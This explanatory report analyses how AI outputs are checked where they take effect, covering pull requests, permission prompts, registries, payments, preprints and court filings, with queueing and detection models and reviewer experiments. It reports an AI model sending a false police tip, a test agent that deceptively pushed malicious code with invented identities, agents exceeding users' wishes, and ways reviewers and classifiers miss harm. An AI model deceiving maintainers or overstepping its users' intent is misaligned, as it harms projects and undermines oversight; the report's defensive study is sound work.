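# Checking AI outputs where they are accepted: code review, transaction approval and publication checks

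## What an acceptance point is

An acceptance point is the step at which the person, system or institution receiving an AI output decides whether it takes effect. For example, a volunteer who maintains free software reads a proposed change and adds it to the program or rejects it, and a bank's computer approves or declines a charge. Such steps are much older than AI. People built them to handle submissions from other people, but they now also handle submissions from AI agents, which are systems that complete a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or sending forms. The submitter is the person or agent that sends an output. The reviewer is the person or program that decides on it or advises on the decision.

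Checking has become the slow part of the work. The software engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Human reading speed has not changed, but an agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

### Checks at the receiving end

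Most work on AI safety focuses on the side that produces the output. Developers train a model to avoid harmful acts and refuse certain requests, and the company or user running an agent may monitor it as it works. Whoever applies these controls can often see the agent's instructions and the commands it has run, and can switch it off. A reviewer at an acceptance point usually has only the submission and an account name.

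From that position, a maintainer (a person with authority to accept changes to a software project) can set a rule that covers every agent, whichever company made it, including agents whose developers took no care over safety. But the receiver may not know which agent sent the submission, who developed it, whom to contact, or even that the submitter is an AI. A model made by the AI company Anthropic sent a false homicide tip to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company notified the police on October 7, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

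The same gap is routine in US federal courts. Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (reprinted in Elias, Muller, Rantanen et al., *Title II. Commencing an Action*, 2026) treats a filing as signed if a person authorizes it, files it through their own electronic account and puts their name in the signature block. The clerk therefore sees a lawyer's name whether the lawyer or a model drafted the text. Some platforms can identify their own agents. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, can apply special rules to its coding agent, Copilot, because Copilot submits work under its own name. Those rules don't apply to an agent working through an ordinary user account, because its work appears under that user's name.

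### The path of one code change

Suppose one of the two maintainers of a small Python library asks Copilot to fix a bug in how the library reads dates. Copilot edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch. Nothing outside the branch has changed yet, and deleting the branch would discard the edits.

Copilot then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers can discuss, reject or merge (accept into the project's code). Before anyone reads the proposal, the maintainers will normally want to run automated tests and scans. Running them requires some trust, because the project's machines execute code the agent wrote, sometimes with passwords or access keys available to it. GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor. The workflows that run these checks wait until a person clicks a button, though GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot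 coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that removes the wait. A maintainer who clicks without reviewing the changes may run a workflow that the agent has rewritten, so GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises particular care with changes to workflow files.

Review comes next. A project can require a set number of approvals and a pass on named checks before any merge, but GitHub's *About protected branches* lists both as options that someone has to turn on, and by default neither applies to the project's administrators. If this library does require an approval, the second maintainer has to read the change, because GitHub does not count the requester's own approval of a Copilot pull request. The second maintainer will have read only the version they approved. If the agent adds lines later, the approval lapses only if the project has chosen that setting. Otherwise,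 the new lines can be merged unread.

The reviewer can also be a program. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able since September 2026 to let Copilot give approvals that count towards the required number, for the whole project or for chosen files. The option is off by default. GitHub can also merge a pull request automatically once it meets every requirement. A project that needs one approval and turns on both features can therefore accept a change that no person has read.

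If maintainers refuse a change before it is merged, they have nothing to undo. After the merge, they can only revert the change, meaning undo it. GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* describes doing this with a second pull request that reverses the first. The second request must also be merged, and someone may have to resolve conflicts with later work by hand.

Maintainers can also stop the change at release, when they bundle recent changes into a numbered version and upload it to a package registry, a public store from which software is installed automatically. Reverting the change between merge and release still protects everyone who installs only released versions. After release, other people's programs may fetch the new version without any of those people reading it, and the version becomes harder to withdraw. On the JavaScript registry npm, a published version can never change. The author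 of a new package may remove it within 72 hours if no other package depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have a single owner. If it doesn't qualify for removal, the author can attach a warning, but people can still install the package. Removing a package from the registry does not delete copies already on other computers, and reverting the change cannot recover a password that the code has already sent to a stranger.

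### Other acceptance points

A permission prompt is a request for an agent's user to approve one action before the agent carries it out. In Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. This makes the acceptance point very close to a control on the agent itself.

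Package uploads get most of their scrutiny after publication. PyPI, the Python package registry, automatically checks the format of uploads and can reject one if, for instance, its version label exceeds 128 characters. But it relies heavily on reports after publication to find malware. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes how administrators hide a reported project from installation tools while they decide whether to delete it.

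When an AI agent pays by card, the bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment within seconds. Software makes nearly all of these decisions, based on the amount, the merchant and the card's history. An ordinary request doesn't have to indicate that an agent placed the order rather than the cardholder. The cardholder can dispute the charge later, and the bank may then recover the money from the merchant.

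Scientists post papers on preprint servers before journal review. On arXiv, the best known of these servers, volunteer moderators may screen ten papers in about ten minutes on a typical day, according to the site's page *Volunteer Moderators*. If a moderator does nothing, the paper is posted. An author who later withdraws it adds a new version marked as withdrawn, but the full text of earlier versions stays readable, according to arXiv's instructions in *Withdrawing an article*.

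A filing in a US federal court reaches the other parties before the court has checked it. The electronic system automatically emails them a notice, and the filer cannot edit or delete the document afterwards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from PACER, the federal courts' electronic records service. The clerk's office then reviews the filing for quality control, according to PACER's *File a Case*. The federal court in South Carolina does this within 24 hours, and its *Quality Assurance Process* lists faults such as a wrong case number or an illegible page. The judge and the opposing side deal with whether the contents are true. Rule 11, as reproduced by CounselStack, places the first responsibility on whoever presents the paper, because by presenting it they certify it to the best of their knowledge.

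A public tip form takes text from anyone with a web browser. In the Philadelphia case, a spam filter removed an AI model's false tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

| Acceptance point | Who decides | Before or after the effect | What the reviewer can see | Can anyone undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
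| Pull request | Maintainers, or a program they authorize | Before | Changed lines, description, test results | Yes, by a revert; copies elsewhere remain |
| Permission prompt | The agent's user, or a classifier | Before | One proposed action | An edit, usually; a sent message, no |
| Package upload | Format checks, then administrators | Format before, malware mostly after | Package files, the uploader's account, reports | Partly; installed copies remain |
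| Card payment | The card issuer's software | Before | Amount, merchant, card history | Often, by refund or dispute |
| Preprint | Volunteer moderators | Before | The whole paper | Partly; old versions stay readable |
| Court filing | Clerk on form, judge on substance | After | The document and the filer's name | Partly; the court can correct or strike it |
| Public tip form | Spam filter, then police staff | Before police act | The message and any contact details | A discarded tip has no effect; staff time is lost |

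How much checking is worthwhile depends heavily on the last column. Osmani writes that a code change to a prototype nobody uses needs a very different review from one to a system holding customers' money, even when the changed lines are identical.

### False accepts, false rejects and the base rate

A reviewer can err by accepting a harmful or invalid submission (a false accept) or by rejecting a sound one (a false reject). How often each occurs depends partly on the reviewer's skill and partly on the base rate, the share of submissions that are harmful or invalid.

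If 20 of 1,000 pull requests are harmful, the base rate is 2%. A reviewer who stops 15 of those 20 and wrongly refuses 5% of the 980 sound ones makes 5 false accepts and 49 false rejects. Only 15 of the 64 refusals, or 23%, are correct, so most people whose work is refused have good reason to complain. If 200 of the 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer with the same error rates would refuse 190, and 79% of those refusals would be correct.

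Counting mistakes alone can mislead. At the 2% base rate, a reviewer who accepted everything unread would make 20 mistakes, while the careful reviewer makes 54. Careful review is worth having only if a false accept does much more harm than a false reject. It does when the change steals passwords, but it may not when the change misspells a menu item.

### Three kinds of trouble

Bad submissions arrive for different reasons, and a check that copes well with one may do little about another.

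Many poor submissions are sent in good faith. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* observes that most contributors to open-source projects mean well, but generative AI has reduced the effort of producing a contribution without reducing the effort of reviewing it. These submitters have nothing to hide and will often follow a rule once they know it, so suitable measures include published standards, a cap on submissions or a requirement to discuss a change before sending it.

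Deliberate abuse by people calls for different defenses, because a thief with a stolen card or a programmer planting malware studies the rules to get round them. Reputation is a weak guide here, since malware has appeared on PyPI in new releases of established projects after somebody took over an account. Account security, close inspection of the contents and fast removal matter more.

An agent may also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026 an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. Nobody had instructed it to deceive, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, which separates this danger from deliberate misuse by people. The two would look much the same to the maintainer, so the maintainer has to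 inspect the code in either case. The threat of a ban or prosecution may deter a fraudster, but it won't stop an agent whose operator doesn't know what it is doing. Alerting the operator could stop the agent quickly, if the maintainer can find out who the operator is.

### Kinds of evidence

How well checks at acceptance points work can be partly calculated. Queueing theory and detection theory can be used to derive what must happen when submissions arrive faster than reviewers can check them or when harms are rare, but the calculations require arrival and error rates that the theories don't provide. Experiments can provide some of these rates. Researchers plant harmful actions, so they know which ones reviewers should stop and can count how many they do, though participants may pay more or less attention in a study than they do at work.

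Company and code-repository records cover a large amount of real work. They show how long review takes and how much maintainers merge or later revert, but they reveal a false accept only if somebody notices it. Researchers can learn why reviewers skim or feel overloaded from surveys and interviews, but these rely on what people report about themselves. Publishers, courts and payment firms keep records of refusals, sanctions and losses, which help show what a rule catches and what it misses.

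Case reports from single projects describe what maintainers tried when submissions surged, usually with no similar project that made no changes for comparison. Incident reports can show that a particular failure or rescue is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens, because an attempt that succeeds unnoticed is never reported.

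## Theory: queues, rare harms and the cost of submitting

Reviewers often fall behind suddenly. A maintainer who answers pull requests within hours when eight arrive each day may face an ever-growing backlog when ten do, even though each request takes no more work. Queueing theory, which Agner Krarup Erlang began by modeling calls at the Copenhagen telephone exchange, explains this with very few assumptions.

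### One reviewer and a queue

In the simplest model, one reviewer takes submissions in the order they arrive. Submissions arrive at random and independently of one another, averaging *a* per day, and a busy reviewer decides an average of *m* per day. Review times also vary at random, and a review already under way has the same expected time left as one just starting. Nobody withdraws a submission because of the wait.

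Call the mean time from submission to decision W and the mean number of undecided submissions L. A new arrival finds L submissions ahead of it on average. The reviewer needs 1/m of a day for each of them and for the new arrival itself, so W = (L + 1)/m. If the queue is stable, L also equals aW, since a submissions arrive each day and each stays for W days. Replacing L with aW and rearranging gives

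W = 1/(m − a).

If the reviewer can decide ten submissions a day and eight arrive, the mean wait is half a day. At 9.5 arrivals it is two days, so a 19% rise in submissions makes the wait four times as long. At ten arrivals, the wait has no stable average and the backlog grows without limit, even though capacity equals demand, because the reviewer can't use idle time on a quiet day to decide submissions that haven't arrived yet. At twelve arrivals, the backlog grows by about two a day, or 60 a month.

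Some work varies more in length than this model assumes, and that variation also lengthens queues. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, compare two ways of doing the same tasks. By hand, a task takes an hour on average and seldom much more or less. With an AI draft, the average falls to 51 minutes. Most drafts need only a half-hour check, but 15% contain an error that the check misses and that later takes hours to repair. Other tasks wait during the repair. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait before work starts of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, even though the average task is shorter with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI, because the team working by hand then has so little spare capacity that even a small time saving shortens the wait a lot.

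### Spreading attention thinner

Many reviewers have a fixed number of hours, so when submissions increase, they spend less time on each one instead of letting the queue grow. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines "verification pressure" as the number of claims arriving, multiplied by the effort needed to check one and divided by the capacity to check. Once this ratio exceeds one, reviewers can't check everything properly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if the volume stays above capacity, review becomes nominal.

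How much accuracy suffers depends on how quickly a reviewer finds faults. Search theory deals with a similar problem, and Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, developed methods for calculating an observer's chance of detecting a target. A common assumption in the field is that this chance is 1 − exp(−kt) after t minutes of searching, where k measures the searcher's speed. Under this assumption, someone who hasn't yet found the target has the same chance of finding it in the next minute as in any earlier one. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the assumption fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others.

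Suppose it holds for code review, and that a reviewer who reads for 30 minutes finds a harmful fault 90% of the time. In another 30 minutes, the reviewer would find 90% of the faults that remained, for a total of 99%. In only six minutes, the reviewer would find 37%. Suppose also that the reviewer has ten hours to divide equally among all submissions, 1% of which are harmful.

| Submissions | Minutes for each | Chance of finding a fault | Expected harmful submissions | Expected false accepts |
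|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 12 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 6 | 37% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 3 | 21% | 2 | 1.59 |

Going from 20 submissions to 100 multiplies the expected false accepts by about 32, because there are five times as many harmful submissions and each is more than six times as likely to be accepted. The project's response times would not reveal this, since everyone still gets an answer within ten hours.

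The formula probably overestimates how much hurried reviewers catch. A person may need five minutes just to work out what a change is for, and would find almost nothing in that time. It also overestimates how much patient reviewers catch, because some faults don't show in the text. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for this by adding a minimum miss rate that more reading can't reduce.

Giving every submission equal review time makes sense only if all submissions look equally risky. When some look worse, a reviewer should spend more time on those, and may reasonably skip others. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the first minute spent on a draft is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the loss from keeping everything else waiting. The loss from delay rises with congestion, and so does the risk threshold above which a draft is worth reading. In one of their examples, risky drafts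 become more common, the queue gets busier, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passes a draft with a 30% chance of containing an error without reading it. Skimming can therefore be a sensible response to overload, even by a conscientious reviewer, and telling reviewers to be more careful will not give them more time.

A project could restore the time by refusing some submissions unread. Refusing 80 of the 100 submissions at random would bring the expected false accepts back to 0.02, but about 79 of the refused submissions would be sound. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) examines a gentler version, in which scientists volunteer their papers for a small chance of random rejection. In its model, the lottery works best when only the weaker papers enter, and the gain in accuracy can more than make up for a doubling of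 the random error in reviewers' scores. However, this relies on error falling very steeply as the load falls. With the steepness Tang and colleagues use, removing 10% of papers cuts the error by more than half. In the shared-attention model, refusing 10% of submissions at random reduces the chance of missing a fault only from 63% to 60%. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the data for settling the true steepness are limited.

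### When harm is rare

Even a reviewer with enough time can refuse more sound work than harmful work, as in the earlier example with a 2% base rate. The problem gets worse when harm is rarer. Suppose two of 1,000 submissions are harmful, and a reviewer flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. On average, the reviewer raises 1.8 correct flags and 49.9 wrong ones, so only about 3.5% of flags are correct.

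In general, if q is the base rate, h the share of harmful submissions that the reviewer flags and f the share of sound ones, the proportion of correct flags is

qh / (qh + (1 − q)f).

When q is tiny, f matters far more than h. Catching every harmful submission would raise the proportion of correct flags from 3.5% to only 3.9%, while halving the number of wrong flags would raise it to 6.7%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this calculation for software that monitors a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from two attempted intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson believed that, with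 so many false alarms, the security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. He had no measurements of this, but he repeated advice from the security trade to get past an alarm system in the daytime, when the staff are used to false alarms.

A reviewer can get fewer false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before flagging anything, but will then miss more harm. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off with a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, running from flagging nothing to flagging everything. The curve depends on the reviewer's skill, and the reviewer's position on it depends on how much evidence they demand.

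Reducing false flags can greatly reduce the share of harmful submissions caught. Suppose the reviewer above, who catches 90% of harmful submissions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, judges how suspicious each submission looks, and these judgments form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for sound submissions and one for harmful ones. If the reviewer raised the threshold for flagging until half of all flags were correct, they would catch only about 41% of the harmful submissions. A project that tells its reviewers to stop bothering honest contributors may cause a similar drop without realizing it.

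It is often better to treat a flag as a reason to look again. If a second reviewer with the same error rates examines only the flagged submissions, and makes mistakes independently of the first, about 39% of the submissions that both flag will be harmful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly proposes waiting for further signals before responding to a possible network intrusion, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting works when staff can keep watching a suspicious user, but it is less useful for a card payment that needs an answer in seconds.

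### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A second reviewer can also check every submission, with either reviewer able to refuse it. If each misses 20% of harmful submissions and their errors are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same ones, the pair still misses 20%. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is 4% plus 16% times the correlation between their misses. Adding a reviewer also means more sound work is wrongly refused. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of it, two independent reviewers together refuse nearly 10%.

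An AI reviewer that runs on the same model as the author is close to the worst case. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that the two have the same training data and therefore the same gaps, so their joint miss rate approaches that of one reviewer alone. The reviewer's average miss rate may understate the problem. If the author made an error because its training left out some fact, the reviewer is unusually likely to miss it, however well it catches other authors' mistakes.

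Zietsman's small experiments show how this happens. In one, a Python function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Anthropic's Claude reviewed it five times and each time stated that the swapped values were correct. OpenAI's Codex also missed the error in all five of its reviews, while Google's Gemini found it every time. None of the four AI reviewers caught a function that broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes. Tests that specified the expected behavior caught all the faults, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the faults were. Ordinary tests would not have that advantage, but a test written from the actual rule would still add information that the models lack.

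Choosing a reviewer model from another company only partly reduces the risk of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

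Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If the same correlation held for the two reviewers who each miss 20%, about 13% of faults would get past both. That is better than 20%, but much worse than the 4% a project might expect. The 13% is only a rough guide, because judging answers is a different task from finding faults in code.

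Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the leading models and weaker ones that anyone can download. Yet a majority vote among the three leading models was slightly more accurate (93.3%) than a vote among a larger, mixed panel (91.5%). A reviewer that makes different mistakes is of limited use if it makes many more of them. Differences in ability also complicate the result in Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Adding a different model found more planted errors than repeating the review with the model that wrote the work, but the different model may simply have been a better reviewer.

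### Why people send weak submissions

So far the number of submissions has been treated as fixed, but submitters choose whether to submit. Suppose a submitter has a chance p of success, gains b from it and spends c on preparing the submission. If they care only about their own expected gain, they submit whenever pb is greater than c, however much of the reviewer's time it takes.

Suppose a project pays $500 for a valid security report. When a report took $200 worth of work, submitting one made financial sense only with at least a 40% chance of success. If an AI agent can produce a report for $2, a 0.4% chance is enough, and a submitter with a 5% chance expects to gain $23. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says one report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's time, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. At $50 an hour,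 a four-hour check costs the project $200, almost nine times the submitter's expected gain.

Overload makes this worse, because p depends on how well reviewers check. In the shared-attention model, a harmful submission has a 10% chance of getting through when there are 20 submissions and a 63% chance when there are 100. More people then find it worthwhile to submit harmful work, which leaves even less time for each submission. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a model by Bergstrom and Gross of this loop in scientific publishing, and *AI and Publication Commons* analyzes how AI assistance can set off the same congestion at leading journals. No individual author can stop the congestion by holding back a paper, because one paper barely changes the total load.

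### Deposits, caps and rewards

A deposit D that the project returns only on acceptance makes failure more expensive, so the submitter sends only when pb exceeds c + (1 − p)D. A cap limits the number of submissions from each person, and ending a reward reduces b. The table applies each measure to two people reporting security flaws for the $500 reward. One uses an agent to send many weak reports, each of which costs $2 and has a 5% chance of success. The other is a careful researcher who spends $200 worth of time on a report with an 80% chance. Both also value public credit for a valid report at $20, but the table counts this only after the cash reward ends, to keep the sums simple.

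| Measure | Sender of weak reports | Careful researcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sends many; expects to gain $23 on each | Sends; expects to gain $200 |
| $50 deposit | Stays away; would expect to lose $24.50 | Sends; expects to gain $190 |
| Cap of one a month | Sends only one | Sends the best one |
| No cash reward | Stays away; would expect to lose $1 | Stays away; would expect to lose $184 |

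The deposit works best here because it costs little to people who are usually right. But it excludes anyone who can't spare $50 for a few weeks, and newcomers who can't tell whether their report is good enough. It also relies on accurate reviewers, since a false rejection takes money from someone who did nothing wrong.

A fee, which the submitter never gets back, has similar problems. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) points out that a fee selects the people who value an attempt most, who need not be the people with the best work. Of the 500 economics journals Fourie surveyed, 113 charge one. A rejected author can usually try another journal, so the gain from acceptance is only the difference between publishing in this journal and publishing in the next. A fee that merely sends the paper to another journal saves no reviewing time overall. Fourie also notes that waiting acts like a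 fee, because a slow decision makes acceptance worth less. A long queue can therefore deter some human authors, but it will hardly deter an agent that loses nothing by waiting.

A cap helps by making submitters choose among their own drafts. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, assumes that the quality of an author's papers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the author can send only two and picks the best, their average quality is 0.70 when there are four drafts to choose from and 0.86 when there are ten. Under a cap, easier drafting can therefore improve what reviewers receive, if authors know which of their drafts are best. Lawford cites some evidence that they do. At one conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. At another conference, in computer science, authors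 typically expected a 70% chance of acceptance when the true rate was about 25%, which suggests that a fee would deter too few of them.

Lawford then compares a cap with a fee that produces the same number of submissions. The fee does better if everyone finds it equally burdensome, because an author with an unusually strong set of papers can send more of them. The cap does better once the burden varies enough between authors. With ten drafts, a cap of two and equal underlying quality across authors, the threshold is a standard deviation of about 15% of the average burden. As drafts become more plentiful, the fee has to rise to keep submissions down and may eventually shut some authors out.

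A cap on submissions shuts nobody out, but it holds back the most productive honest contributors. It also doesn't limit the number of contributors. Lawford notes that co-authors can get around a per-submitter limit like arXiv's by taking turns to submit. Where accounts are free, one person can create as many as they like.

Ending a reward is crude in a different way. The careful researcher stops reporting because the work costs $200, but someone who can produce a report for $2, with a 30% chance of success, would still send it for the credit alone. Curl, a widely used data transfer program, dropped its cash rewards to reduce the incentive for low-quality reports. A project that does this may keep people who would have helped for nothing, but it can lose specialists who need to earn a living from finding flaws.

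None of these measures is designed for an agent that pursues acceptance itself, such as the AISI test agent that tried to get malicious code into a real project. If such an agent weighs acceptance as a person would weigh $10,000, a 5% chance of acceptance is worth $500 to it, and the $50 deposit makes little difference. The deposit would have to exceed $524 to deter it, and every honest contributor would have to put up the same sum. The project also returns the deposit if the malicious code gets through. The agent may be spending its operator's money, and losing that may not affect its choices. A deposit of almost any size can still stop an agent that has no means of paying, and the payment record may help the project find the operator.

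### What the models leave out

All these models hold the reviewer's skill fixed. In practice, maintainers learn which parts of a program are fragile and which contributors are reliable, so they may find faults faster. But they have few chances to learn about rare harms. At 100 submissions a week and two harmful ones per 1,000, a reviewer receives a harmful one every five weeks on average and may never find out about those they miss. They see false alarms much more often, and may learn from them to stop looking.

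The amount of reviewing time is also not fixed. In Achim's model of scientific publishing, reviewers give more time when they expect it to establish something valuable. Ambitious papers used to be hard for weaker researchers to produce, which helped editors direct reviewers to the better work. As production becomes easier, this signal weakens, the papers sent to reviewers become less valuable, and some reviewers may withdraw. If editors can observe quality directly, easier production never reduces reviewing time or verified knowledge in the model, and may increase both. Better initial screening could therefore help keep reviewers as well as save their time.

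Submitters adapt too. A fixed chance of detection is a reasonable assumption for honest mistakes, but an attacker can split a harmful change into several innocent-looking ones or wait for a busy week. If a project uses a publicly available AI reviewer, the attacker can also test versions on it in private. If the reviewer catches each version with an independent 90% probability, the attacker would need ten attempts on average to find one that passes, and the project would see only that one.

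Finally, automation can speed up review as well as writing. If tools double both the arrivals and the capacity in the first example, from 9.5 and 10 a day to 19 and 20, the mean wait falls from two days to one. But tools that write code may not save reviewers any time. Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that review times rose after firms adopted coding agents. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI drafts can help an overloaded team keep up only if checking them, plus repairing the errors that slip through, takes less time than doing the work by hand. With their figures of an hour by hand and 51 minutes with AI, a team that receives 1.1 tasks an hour must use AI for at least 61% of them to keep up. At 1.2 tasks an hour, it can't keep up even if it uses AI for all of them.

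As submissions increase, a reviewer has to speed up more to hold the number of false accepts constant than to stay as accurate on each submission. If submissions rise from 20 to 100 in the shared-attention model, a reviewer who finds faults five times as fast is again 90% accurate on each one. But there are also five times as many harmful submissions, so expected false accepts rise from 0.02 to 0.1. To bring them back to 0.02, the reviewer would have to find faults about 8.5 times as fast as originally.

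## Experiments: how often reviewers stop harmful actions

Anthropic paid for a test of permission prompts before it changed how Claude Code handles approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and 910 approved it.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything harmful. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

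It isn't clear how much the testers knew about such commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart. Someone who rarely uses a command line might approve a destructive command even after reading it carefully.

The classifier and the testers both stopped 137 commands. The classifier alone stopped another 800, the testers alone stopped six, and neither stopped 110. Letting either one refuse a command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier stopped without the testers. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch.

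Anthropic gives no false-reject rate for either side of this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

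These figures come from two stages. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. A slower check of the flagged actions cut the false rejects to 0.4%, but it also released some harmful actions, which raised the miss rate to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

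Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the August results to support a new default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It says companies adopting auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. In an Anthropic blog post, *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. An outside evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that an earlier version missed far more than 17% on deliberately ambiguous tasks, particularly because auto mode does not send file edits inside the project to the classifier. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting. But in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also asks for more independent confirmation that auto mode resists prompt injection, in which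 someone hides instructions for an agent in material it reads.

Anthropic commissioned an outside test of prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

Evidence from real use is consistent with the main experiment but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

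### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to the March account and 97% according to the August one. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% deserved refusal. The rate could have risen because users became more careless or because newer models propose fewer bad commands.

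Users also influence which prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Approval rates don't count the actions these settings allow.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may well read plans more closely, since a plan comes before substantial work and describes it in ordinary language. But people also reject safe plans because they'd prefer a different approach, and they seldom have such preferences about a command that lists files. The difference between 3% and 39% therefore can't measure how much more closely they read plans.

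The planted commands are more informative because every approval was a mistake. If the testers refused ordinary prompts about as rarely as real users do, their 13.6% refusal rate for planted commands means they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent. Testers who saw the dangerous command after 50 or more other prompts refused it about 5% of the time, hardly more often than users refuse prompts in general.

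### Fatigue and rarity

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention when they must approve many mostly harmless requests. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. But each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people. The late group may have contained more testers who clicked quickly, since they would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the dangerous command.

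Fatigue also leads people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine without showing what the script does.

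People also miss things because they rarely encounter them, even when they aren't tired. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were that rare, people gave up searching sooner.

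Some of these misses were keypress errors. People who answer "no" again and again may press the wrong key before they can stop themselves. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*) let people correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that corrections didn't remove the effect in harder searches that resembled baggage screening.

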